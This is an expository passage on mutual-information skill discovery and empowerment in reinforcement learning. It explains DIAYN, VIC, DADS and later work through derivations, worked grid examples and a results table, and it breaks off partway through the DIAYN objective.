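# Mutual-Information Skill Discovery and Empowerment

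## Skills, state distributions and mutual information

Mutual-information skill discovery is a family of reinforcement learning methods that train an agent without a supplied reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In skill discovery, the training procedure gives the agent a random code before each episode, then reinforces behaviour from which an observer could work out the code. With enough training, different codes produce different behaviours. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) applied its version, DIAYN, to the half cheetah, a simulated running robot, and obtained codes for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, for flips and for falling over.

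It would be convenient for an agent to do most of its learning before anyone specifies a task. In some environments the agent gets no reward until it happens to reach the goal, and in others a person has to judge each attempt, whereas letting the agent move about takes almost no effort. The behaviours learned this way may or may not suit later tasks. Discussing whether they do requires a way to describe behaviour and a way to measure how much can be inferred from it about the code that produced it.

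### Policies and the states they visit

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over initial states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without the reward function. It keeps the discount factor, which now determines how far ahead states count.

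A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A skill-conditioned policy π(a|s,z) also takes the skill z as input. The training procedure samples z from a distribution p(z) before an episode, or a segment of one, and holds it constant until the end, so a single neural network contains one behaviour for each value of z. These values may be the whole numbers from 1 to N or vectors of real numbers. There are infinitely many such vectors, and neighbouring ones should produce similar behaviour. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, use "skill" for the policy that results from fixing z, while Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, use the term "options". The difference in terminology matters little because each value of z determines exactly one policy.

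To compare behaviours one needs to know which states a policy visits, and how much. The standard summary is the discounted state occupancy:

ρ^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P^π(s_t = s), with t running from 0 to infinity

P^π(s_t = s) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step t. Each step is weighted γ times as much as the step before it. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the occupancies a probability distribution over states.

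Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give an equivalent interpretation that is easier to picture. The agent follows the policy, and at every step, starting with the first state, the run stops with probability 1 − γ. The occupancy of s is the probability that the agent is in s when the run stops. Suppose the agent starts in a doorway, enters a room on its first move and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the doorway has occupancy 0.1 and the room 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the occupancies are 0.01 and 0.99, because the run lasts 99 steps on average instead of 9.

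Occupancies are useful because they contain everything about a policy that affects its expected return under a state-based reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses the identity that the expected discounted sum of rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the average reward under the occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same expected return for every reward that depends only on the state, however different their individual movements look. The dynamics limit which distributions over states an agent can produce, and the achievable ones form a convex region called the occupancy polytope.

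Each skill z has its own state occupancy, ρ(s|z). Averaging over the skills gives ρ(s) = Σ_z p(z) ρ(s|z), the state distribution an observer should expect without knowing which skill is running.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how uncertain its value is. Its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely skills has 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. Many papers in this field, including DIAYN, use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

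To compare two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, one can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when P assigns high probability to outcomes that are rare under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

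Mutual information between states and skills is then the average divergence of each skill's occupancy from the mixture of them all:

I(S;Z) = Σ_z p(z) D_KL(ρ(s|z)‖ρ(s))

The mutual information between skills and states is zero if every skill visits the same states in the same proportions. It grows as the skills' state distributions diverge from their average. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call methods that train a skill-conditioned policy to maximize this quantity "mutual information skill learning" (MISL).

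Two other ways of writing the same quantity matter more in practice. Written out in full, it is the average of log [ρ(s|z)/ρ(s)] over pairs of skill and state. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives a part that equals −H(S|Z) and a part that equals H(S). But Bayes' rule also makes ρ(s|z)/ρ(s) equal to p(z|s)/p(z), where p(z|s) is the probability of the skill given the state, and splitting *that* ratio gives −H(Z|S) and H(Z). Hence

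I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) (the reverse form)

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) (the forward form)

Campos and colleagues call these the reverse and forward forms, following Gregor and colleagues. The reverse form, H(Z) − H(Z|S), measures how much seeing a state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the skill. The forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), is large when states vary widely across skills but little within each skill. The two forms are always equal, but they differ as starting points for an algorithm because the unknown distributions are p(z|s) in the reverse form and ρ(s|z) and ρ(s) in the forward form. The reverse form also shows that N discrete skills can yield at most log N of mutual information, since H(Z) is at most log N and H(Z|S) cannot be negative.

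### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two skills and chooses between them by coin toss. With skill 1 it heads for the left cell of a small grid, and with skill 2 it heads for the right cell. The floor is slippery, so one run in ten ends in the wrong cell. Let S be the cell where the run ends.

Before looking, the observer has H(Z) = 1 bit of uncertainty. If the agent turns up in the left cell, the observer assigns probability 0.9 to skill 1 and 0.1 to skill 2; the right cell gives the mirror image. The uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy

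h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

so I(S;Z) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. The forward form leads to the same place. Both cells are equally common overall, which makes H(S) = 1, and under either skill the final cell has entropy h(0.1). So does the definition by divergence: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53.

An observer who names the likelier skill will be right nine times in ten, yet the cell carries only a little over half a bit of information about the skill. Even occasional errors reduce the mutual information substantially. It rises to 0.71 bits if one run in twenty ends in the wrong cell, and to 0.92 bits if one in a hundred does. If half the runs end in the wrong cell, it is zero. If every run did, it would be a full bit, because an observer who knew about the reversal could always identify the skill. Mutual information depends only on how reliably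 the skill and the state go together, regardless of which state the skill was meant to reach.

The same example serves to introduce channel capacity. In information theory a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with given probabilities, and in this case a skill goes in and a cell comes out. The capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

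C = max over p(z) of I(S;Z)

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, stress that mutual information depends on both the channel and how often each input is used, whereas capacity depends only on the channel. On the slippery floor, choosing the skills with equal probability maximizes the mutual information, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. Running skill 1 nine times in ten would lower the mutual information to 0.21 bits.

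Choosing options uniformly does not always maximize the mutual information between the option and the final state. Gregor and colleagues describe an agent with three options, of which the first always ends in one state and the other two always end in another. Choosing uniformly yields about 0.92 bits. Choosing the first option half the time yields 1 bit, which is the capacity, no matter how the agent divides the other half between the second and third options, since both end in the same state.

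In skill learning, the policy is part of the channel, so training raises the mutual information by changing what each z does. The textbook definition of capacity excludes this because it assumes a fixed channel. This is one reason the mutual information of a particular set of skills differs from the empowerment of a state, though the two are closely related.

### Which states the observer sees

So far S has stood sometimes for a state drawn from the occupancy and sometimes for the state at the end of a run. Methods differ on this point, and the difference affects what counts as a distinct skill. Gregor and colleagues look at the final state only. The observer in DIAYN sees each state along the way. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, whose method has the short name DADS, use the next state S′ given the current state S, and for them the two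 forms read

I(S′;Z|S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|S′,S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z)

Two equally likely skills that walk round a circular corridor in opposite directions, each from a random starting point, have identical occupancies. A single state therefore carries no information about the skill, so I(S;Z) is zero, but I(S′;Z|S) is one bit because a single step identifies the skill. An agent trained on states alone would have no incentive to tell these two behaviours apart.

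Whether two actions count as different also depends on how much of the state the observer can see. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example in *Empowerment* of turning a page with the left hand or the right. An observer who sees only which page is open afterwards can't tell these actions apart, but one who also feels the hands move can.

### Pretraining first, a task later

Work with skills normally has two stages. In the first, the agent interacts with the environment without a task reward and learns π(a|s,z). In the second, a reward function specifies a task, and the problem is how to use the learned skills for it.

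The simplest way to use learned skills on a task is to try each one and keep the one that scores highest. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues then used that skill as the starting point for ordinary training on the task. On three simulated robots (half cheetah, hopper and ant), this reached good performance sooner than training from random weights. Their comparison does not count the pretraining. That is fair when rewards are the hardest part to obtain or when many tasks use the same round of pretraining, but generous when the robot's time is the main constraint.

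When a task requires several skills in succession, one can train a higher-level policy whose actions are the skills. This policy observes the state, selects a skill z, runs it for a fixed number of steps, and then selects again. In DIAYN's tests, each skill ran for 10 steps when a half cheetah had to clear hurdles, and for 100 steps when an ant had to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward only on reaching each waypoint. On both tasks, the higher-level policy did better than the standard algorithms that Eysenbach and colleagues ran without skills. It still has to learn from the task reward, but it makes far fewer decisions than a policy that must choose every joint movement.

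The remaining option is to plan. Along with the skills, DADS learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. Given a task, a planner uses the model to simulate many sequences of skills, scores each simulated path with the reward function, and shifts its search towards the sequences that scored well. After a few rounds, the agent executes the first skill of the plan for a set number of steps, and the planner starts again from the agent's new state. If each skill runs for ten steps, a plan of four skills covers forty steps with only four choices. This requires no further training, but the reward must be computable for states that are only predicted, and the model's errors carry over into the plan.

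### From empowerment to skills

This line of work began in 2005, when Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation, which requires enumerating the possibilities, with a lower bound that neural networks can estimate from images. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), by Gregor and colleagues (2016), replaced fixed action sequences with policies that react to the state. DIAYN (2018) held the distribution over skills constant and scored every state rather than only the last. DADS (2019) used the forward form of the mutual information, which gave it a predictive model for planning.

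## How skill–state mutual information relates to empowerment

Empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the number of steps ahead, but not on what the agent goes on to do. The mutual information in skill learning depends on what one trained policy does from the states where its runs begin. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al.) points out that recent papers do not always distinguish the two. Under the right conditions, this mutual information is a lower bound on empowerment.

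### Action sequences and reachable states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent's next few actions can carry to its later sensor readings. If the sensors show the full state and the agent looks H steps ahead, this is

E_H(s) = max over p(a_1, …, a_H) of I(A_1, …, A_H; S_H | S_0 = s)

The maximum is over distributions of whole action sequences, so it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The definition is also open-loop, meaning the agent picks a sequence at s and carries it out without observing the states it reaches along the way.

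In a deterministic world the formula reduces to counting. The action sequence fixes the final state, so H(S_H|A_1, …, A_H) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is largest when all reachable final states are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by keeping one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences uniformly. Hence

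E_H(s) = log |R_H(s)|

where R_H(s) is the set of states in which the agent can be after H steps.

An agent on a large empty grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put at each step. Two steps allow 25 action sequences but only 13 final cells, so the empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Choosing all 25 sequences equally often would give only 3.54 bits, because several of them lead back to the start. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences and 61 final cells, or 5.93 bits. From a corner, five steps reach only 21 cells, or 4.39 bits.

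On such a grid, empowerment grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Klyubin and colleagues note that it jumps when something new comes within reach, such as an object the agent can move, because the object's possible positions multiply the number of states the agent can reach.

When transitions are noisy, counting reachable states no longer gives the empowerment. On the slippery floor of the earlier example, the agent can reach both cells, so the capacity would be 1 bit in a deterministic world, but it is 0.53 bits.

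### From action sequences to skills

Empowerment computed over action sequences fixed in advance can greatly understate an agent's control. Suppose an agent stands on a turntable between a west room and an east room. On the first step, the turntable leaves it facing north or south at random. On the second step, the agent turns left or right and walks into the room in front of it. Any sequence fixed in advance ends in either room with equal probability, so the open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that sees which way it is facing before it turns can choose its room every time, so its closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

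Klyubin and colleagues mention that empowerment could take such feedback into account, though this would make it harder to compute. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, did this using directed information, a measure for channels in which later inputs can depend on earlier outputs. Skills can also account for feedback, because a skill-conditioned policy chooses each action based on the current state. A fixed action sequence is a special case of such a policy if the policy also receives the number of steps taken as input. Without the step count, the policy cannot go left on its first visit to a cell and right on its second.

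Ji and colleagues adopt skills as the channel's input and also change its output. They replace the state after exactly H steps with S_+, the state at a random stopping time, whose distribution is the discounted state occupancy. With these changes, potential empowerment is

E_pot(s_0) = max over π and p(z|s_0) of I^π(Z; S_+ | S_0 = s_0)

and effective empowerment is

E_eff(π, s_0) = I^π(Z; S_+ | S_0 = s_0), with z drawn uniformly.

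Effective empowerment involves no maximization. If both skills on the slippery floor head left, their effective empowerment is zero, but the potential empowerment of the start state is unchanged. Ji and colleagues attribute the distinction to Capdepuy, who called effective empowerment "actualized empowerment".

### The chain of inequalities

Training adds one more quantity, because the algorithm does not know the true probability of each skill given a state. It uses a discriminator q(z|s) instead. For a fixed start state s_0, with S as whatever state the observer sees, the three quantities stand in this order:

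E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] ≤ I^π(Z; S | S_0 = s_0) ≤ E_pot(s_0)

The left-hand side is the variational lower bound. The mutual information exceeds it by the average of log [p(z|s)/q(z|s)], which is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the discriminator's estimate, averaged over states. This gap cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the discriminator matches the true posterior exactly. The right-hand inequality holds because potential empowerment is a maximum over a set of candidates that includes the trained policy with its skill prior.

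Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, reach the same ordering by a different argument. They define empowerment as the largest mutual information between a randomly chosen policy and the final observation. A skill affects the final observation only through the policy it selects. By the data-processing inequality (processing a signal cannot add information to it), the mutual information between skills and the final observation therefore cannot exceed empowerment.

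The slippery-floor example shows how large the first gap can be. The true posterior gives the likelier skill a probability of 0.9, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A discriminator that gives that skill a probability of 0.6 yields a bound of 0.20 bits. An overconfident discriminator that gives it 0.9999 yields a bound of −0.33 bits, even though mutual information is never negative.

Apart from sampling error, a lower bound of 3 bits guarantees that the start state has a potential empowerment of at least 3 bits. A low value may come from a poor discriminator, from skills that use little of the available control, or from a state that offers little control.

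### Where practice departs from capacity

The guarantee holds only if the start state, the observed S and the class of policies stay the same throughout. Actual methods change these, and they also restrict the choices over which capacity is maximized.

With N discrete skills, skill–state mutual information is at most log N, which can be well below the channel capacity. On the empty grid, eight skills yield at most 3 bits, about half of the 5.93 bits available over five steps. Once an observer can tell the eight skills apart perfectly, the agent can't increase the mutual information any further, even if its runs end in only 8 of the 61 reachable cells.

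Capacity allows any distribution over inputs, but most skill-learning methods use a uniform skill prior. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which this lowers the mutual information. An agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, then lands in one terminal state with probability a/2 and in another otherwise. With two skills, the best choice is a = 0 for one and a = 1 for the other. Under a uniform prior, the mutual information between skill and terminal state is 0.311 bits. Running the a = 1 skill only two-fifths of the time raises it to 0.322 bits, the maximum for two skills.

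The loss there is about three per cent, compared with eight per cent in the three-option example of Gregor and colleagues.

Using more skills removes the problem, because several codes can select the same behaviour. With five equally likely codes, the agent can assign a = 1 to two of them and a = 0 to the other three, which reproduces the optimal proportions exactly. A continuous z can reproduce any proportions. Ji and colleagues prove that, for any skill-conditioned policy and any prior, a relabelled policy under a uniform continuous prior has the same mutual information. They therefore recommend continuous skills, and note that DIAYN and the practical implementation of VIC both use a uniform prior over discrete skills. However, the proof allows any measurable relabelling, and a neural network that maps neighbouring codes to similar behaviour may not learn the required one.

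**Pooled start states.** The definitions above fix the start state. If runs begin in different states and the discriminator does not see which one, the objective is I(S;Z) instead of I(S;Z|S_0). The chain rule for mutual information relates them:

I(S_0;Z) + I(S;Z|S_0) = I(S;Z) + I(S_0;Z|S)

When training draws z independently of the start state, the first term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Z|S_0). In turn, I(S;Z|S_0) is at most the average potential empowerment of the start states.

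Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability. Under skill 1 it stays in that room, and under skill 2 it moves to the other. The starting and final rooms together identify the skill, so I(S;Z|S_0) is 1 bit. The final room alone gives no information about the skill, because under either skill the agent ends in each room half the time.

Klyubin and colleagues similarly distinguish context-free empowerment, which uses one action distribution for all starting states, from contextual empowerment, which takes the state into account and is never smaller. Capdepuy gives two reasons for the gain. Knowing the state makes the effects of actions easier to distinguish, and it lets the agent choose actions that suit the state. Only the first advantage is lost when the discriminator isn't given the start state, because the policy still receives the current state. The agent in the two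 rooms could instead learn "go to A" and "go to B", which provide a full bit of mutual information even if the observer doesn't know the start state. Pooling therefore favours skills that each lead to the same place from every start state, if runs are long enough. The two quantities are equal if all runs begin in the same state, which Ji and colleagues say most MISL methods assume.

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach et al., 2026) treats MISL objectives as variants of Klyubin's empowerment. In some of these variants, the observation is the entire trajectory instead of a single state.

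When skills share a beginning, their mutual information with the state is usually lower if it is computed over all visited states rather than the final state alone. Ji and colleagues analyse an environment in which each of K skills jumps from the start state to its own absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. With probability 1 − γ, the random stopping time falls on the start state, which gives no information about the skill. Otherwise, the state identifies the skill. The mutual information is therefore γ log K. With eight skills and γ = 0.9, this is 2.7 bits, compared with 3 bits for the final state alone.

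Skills can also share less information with the final state than with a randomly stopped state. If two skills visit different rooms and return to the same bench, the final state has no mutual information with the skill, but the states along the way reveal which skill is running. Neither quantity bounds the other in general. The full trajectory carries at least as much information about the skill as either state, because both are drawn from it.

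When skills react to feedback, their mutual information with the state can exceed Klyubin's original, open-loop empowerment. On the turntable, two trained skills share one bit with the state, while open-loop empowerment is zero. The upper bound in the chain of inequalities therefore has to be potential empowerment over policies.

### A value for states or behaviour from a state

Even if all these details matched, training skills would not produce an agent that seeks empowerment. Because empowerment assigns a number to every state, it can serve as a reward for reaching states. Klyubin and colleagues use it this way to control a cart with a hinged pole, whose behaviour maximizes only empowerment. Ji and colleagues define the empowerment-seeking policy, which takes no skill as input, as the one that maximizes the expected value of Σ_t γ^t E_pot(s_t).

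Mohamed and Rezende keep the two kinds of behaviour separate in their algorithm. The agent uses a distribution over action sequences only for internal planning, to calculate the empowerment of each state. It acts using a different policy, which a standard reinforcement learning method trains with the empowerment values as reward.

In MISL the reward depends on the skill. With a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), the left cell of the slippery floor earns a high reward while skill 1 is running and a low one while skill 2 is. No state has a fixed value that would make the agent prefer it under every skill. Ji and colleagues illustrate the contrast with empowerment using a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many routes are available, whereas skills trained at the peak descend in different directions. Skills trained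 in the valley would maximize mutual information from there, and their objective doesn't compare the valley with the peak as a starting point.

One could compare the empowerment of different states by training a separate set of skills from each. Ji and colleagues do the equivalent for small grids by searching over achievable occupancies. They know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous environments.

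### Learning skills and representations with a tighter bound

Levy and colleagues argue that if the usual bound is far below the true mutual information, poor skills need not mean that empowerment is a poor objective. They are responding to work that adds bonus terms to mutual information, or replaces it with another measure, on the grounds that mutual information cannot produce large sets of skills.

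Their diagnosis concerns how VIC and DIAYN alternate between two updates. The first fits the discriminator to the current policy, and the second improves the policy while the discriminator is held fixed. The bound may be tight for the current policy, but it can be loose for every other policy. Suppose one skill could move from a crowded corner to an empty one. A discriminator trained on the new behaviour would identify the skill easily, but the existing one wasn't trained on that skill in that corner and may assign it a low probability. The change would then score poorly even though it would make the skills easier to distinguish.

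Levy and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the policy's parameters θ, making it q(z|o_0, θ, o_n), where o_0 is the first observation and o_n the last. An "actor" network takes the first observation and outputs θ, which contains all the weights of a small skill-conditioned policy. The actor's reward for proposing θ is the variational bound that this policy attains.

The method trains one discriminator and one critic (a network that predicts the reward) for each parameter in θ, because a single critic would have to take all of θ as input, which can contain thousands of numbers. Each pair learns what happens when its parameter varies and the others stay at the actor's current values. The critics' slopes then determine how the actor changes θ. In the experiments, θ had between 392 and 776 parameters, so every actor update required training hundreds of discriminators and critics in parallel.

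The same objective also trains an encoder, a network that compresses observations into the representation on which the policy acts. An encoder that maps every position in a room to one code makes skills unreliable, because "move right" could end almost anywhere along the agent's range. It also forces the agent to use the same skills in opposite corners, where different ones would be useful. Levy and colleagues prove that no encoder has a higher average empowerment than one that outputs a sufficient statistic, a summary that retains everything in the observation that helps predict the next observation. The theorem does not rule out a less informative encoder that does equally well.

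The tests used six simple environments: a square room in which the agent observed its position, the same room with two random numbers added to the observation, and four environments in which the agent saw a 32-by-32 greyscale image. Each skill lasted seven actions, and z was drawn from a continuous uniform distribution. The values are averages of the variational bound, in nats.

| Method | 2D room | Noisy 2D room | Image room | Noisy image room | Crossed corridors | Pushing an object |
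|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Discriminator without θ | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Untrained encoder | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| No encoder | 7.7 | 4.6 | – | – | – | – |
| VIC | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| DIAYN | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| CSF | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Levy and colleagues convert 8.0 nats into about 2,980 skills, the number of equally likely, perfectly distinguishable skills that would carry the same information. The figure depends on how noisy the room is, because in a continuous world without noise there is no limit to how finely skills can divide the space.

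The second row of the table is the best evidence for their diagnosis. There, removing only θ from the discriminator's input lowers the value by 2.5 to 4.0 nats in every environment. The comparisons with earlier methods are harder to interpret because VIC and DIAYN differ from the full method in how they train the policy as well as in the bound. Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), a more recent method, subtracts an additional term from the mutual information during training, so the table does not measure the objective it was trained on. All the values are also lower bounds, so a low score may partly reflect a poor discriminator.

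In the two rooms without images, the raw observation is already a sufficient statistic, so in theory a learned encoder should not beat it. In the noisy room, however, the encoder beat it by 3.0 nats. Levy and colleagues suggest that the encoder helped in practice by separating observations that lie close together but call for different skills.

They then tested the representations on goal-reaching tasks in three of the image environments. Policies that used the trained encoder learned to reach the goals, and learned fastest when they chose among the pretrained skills instead of individual movements. Policies that used an untrained encoder failed at every task.

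The method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which is hard to learn from noisy images. Levy and colleagues chose small environments partly to limit computation and partly because they could see whether the skills covered the reachable positions. They did not test simulated robots such as the ant, so their results don't show whether a tighter bound helps as much when the policy needs far more than a few hundred parameters.

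## Inferring the skill from the states it reaches

The reverse form, H(Z) − H(Z|S), turns skill learning into a classification problem. A classifier predicts which skill the agent was running from the states it reached, and the agent learns to reach states that make the skill easy to predict. With N skills, the classifier only has to output N probabilities. The forward form requires a distribution over states, which is much harder to learn when the states are images.

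### The bound and the training loop

The mutual information is an average over the pairs of skill and state that arise when the agent runs its skills:

I(S;Z) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

Calculating the true posterior p(z|s) would require the occupancy of every skill. Take any learned distribution q(z|s) instead, and add and subtract its logarithm:

I(S;Z) = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] + E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)]

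In each state, the second average weights the skills by p(z|s), which makes it the KL divergence from q(·|s) to the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

Since I(S;Z) does not depend on q, any improvement in the discriminator's average log-probability narrows the gap between the two sides by the same amount. The policy maximizes the same expression. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore call this a cooperative game, and contrast it with adversarial training, where improving one network's objective worsens the other's.

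The loop has four steps:

1. Sample a skill z from p(z) and hold it for the episode.
2. Run the policy π(a|s,z) and record the states.
3. Train the discriminator to predict z from those states. The label is always available, because the procedure chose z itself.
4. Train the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using log q(z|s) − log p(z) as the reward.

Step 4 treats the discriminator as fixed, although the true posterior shifts whenever the policy changes. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) differentiates the mutual information and finds that the terms from this shift sum to zero, so the policy update points in the right direction if q matches the posterior. This holds only for small changes to the policy, so Levy and colleagues wanted a discriminator that also covers policies the agent has not yet tried.

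With ten equally likely skills, log p(z) is log 0.1 and the reward is log(10q), where q is the probability the discriminator gives the right skill. If q is 0.9, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2 nats, and complete certainty raises it only to 2.3. The reward is zero when q is 0.1, the chance level. It has no lower bound, falling to −2.3 nats when q is 0.01 and further as q shrinks. If the discriminator gives one skill a probability of 0.9, divides the rest equally among the other nine, and that skill is right nine times in ten, the average reward is 1.76 nats.

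The log p(z) term affects what the agent learns even though it is constant under a uniform prior. Without it, the reward would be log q(z|s), which is never positive, so the agent would learn to end the episode as soon as it could, for instance by falling over. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward positive wherever the discriminator gives the skill a higher probability than chance, so the agent gains by staying alive. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest dropping the term in environments such as mountain car, where finishing early is desirable.

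### Variational Intrinsic Control

In VIC, Gregor and colleagues give the agent an extra action that ends the option, and the discriminator infers the option from the state where it ended. The agent gets a reward only at the end of the option. The general algorithm also learns the prior over options. After each run, it makes the chosen option more likely if the reward was above the running average for that start state, and less likely if it was below. This running average also estimates empowerment. A learned prior can in theory reach the channel capacity, which a uniform prior can't, but in practice it tends to collapse onto a few options.

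The first test used a fixed uniform prior over 30 options. The agent moved on a grid, and after each step the environment pushed it in a random direction with probability 0.2. Each option ended with probability 0.05 per step, so it lasted 20 steps on average. After training, the options led to well-separated parts of the grid.

A second grid had a safe corridor and an open area whose cells alternated like a checkerboard between allowing only horizontal moves and allowing only vertical ones. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner where it stayed stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes failed, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Open-loop empowerment was therefore highest in the corridor, and in the open area it fell as the sequences grew longer. An agent that maximized it would stay in the corridor. VIC's options react to the current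 state, and its agent learned to travel around the open area.

These results came from a linear model with few options. When Gregor and colleagues substituted neural networks, training failed until they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous space of options, only some runs succeeded. They suspected that the reward was too noisy and changed too much during learning. They also found that the agent rarely explored unfamiliar areas, where the discriminator had not yet learned to recognize its options.

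Their second algorithm, with implicit options, does without z. A policy π^p chooses actions as usual, and a second network π^q guesses each of those actions after being told the final observation x_f. The reward at each step is

log π^q(a_t | history, x_f) − log π^p(a_t | history)

Suppose the agent turns left or right with equal probability, and the final observation shows it in the west room. If π^q gives "left" a probability of 0.95, the reward for turning left is log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats. If the turn had no effect on where the agent ended up, the final observation would not help π^q, and the reward would be zero. Training is easier because π^q has real actions as its targets from the start, and even random behaviour provides useful examples.

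Implicit options worked with neural networks and images. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, runs of 25 steps reached an average empowerment of 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 distinguishable end points, and many of the runs went straight through the narrow doors. In a small grid with three movable blocks, empowerment was 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states. In another environment, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but the environment picked the image of each digit at random. The agent could control 100 pairs of digits, and its empowerment was 4.6 nats, or about 99.5 states, so it ignored the variation in handwriting, which it could not influence.

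Gregor and colleagues also measured how much agents lose by not reacting to the state. In a noisy version of the four-room grid, with options of 25 steps, agents that could observe their surroundings reliably reached about 46 states, while agents that knew only the start and the end reached fewer than five.

Noise also causes a problem for implicit options themselves, as Kwon shows. There the option is the whole trajectory, which contains the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The mutual information between the trajectory and the final state has one term for each action and one for each transition, but VIC's reward includes only the action terms. The omitted part is

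Σ_t log [p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t, s_f) / p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t)]

In a deterministic environment every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. If each step towards a distant room instead succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the run, an agent that reached the room must have succeeded at every step. Each step then adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the omitted sum, which comes to 6.9 nats over ten steps. Omitting the sum therefore makes the reward for reaching distant states too low relative to near ones.

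Kwon proposes to learn the two transition probabilities and add the missing term to the reward. One version requires the number of states to be known in advance. The other avoids this by adding a little noise to the states and modelling the result as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The original and both corrected versions reached the maximum in deterministic grids, but the original fell short of it in stochastic ones. On a 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms, the original did not reach the distant rooms, while the Gaussian version reached all of them. When Kwon added a task reward of 100 for one special room, only the Gaussian version found the best policy.

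Whether omitting the term is an error depends on what the agent is meant to maximize. A trajectory determines its final state, so the corrected objective equals the final state's entropy, H(S_f), whether the variety comes from the agent or the environment. Suppose the agent has only one action, which sends it to one of two rooms with equal probability. The corrected objective is one bit, though the agent controls nothing. VIC's original reward is zero, and so is the empowerment. By the chain rule, the average of the omitted term is the part of the final state's entropy that comes from the environment's randomness. Kwon's experiments show that adding the term helps the agent reach more places, but the resulting objective no longer measures control. Explicit options avoid the issue because the algorithm draws z before any of the environment's random outcomes occur.

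### Diversity Is All You Need

DIAYN applies the discriminator to every state and adds two terms to the objective:

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The first term makes the skill determine which states the agent visits. The middle term rewards the skills, taken together, for acting as randomly as possible in each state. The last term discourages skills that differ only in their actions. For example, a robot arm can grip a cup with more or less force, but an outside observer sees no difference if the cup doesn't move.

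Expanding the mutual informations into entropies cancels H(A|S):

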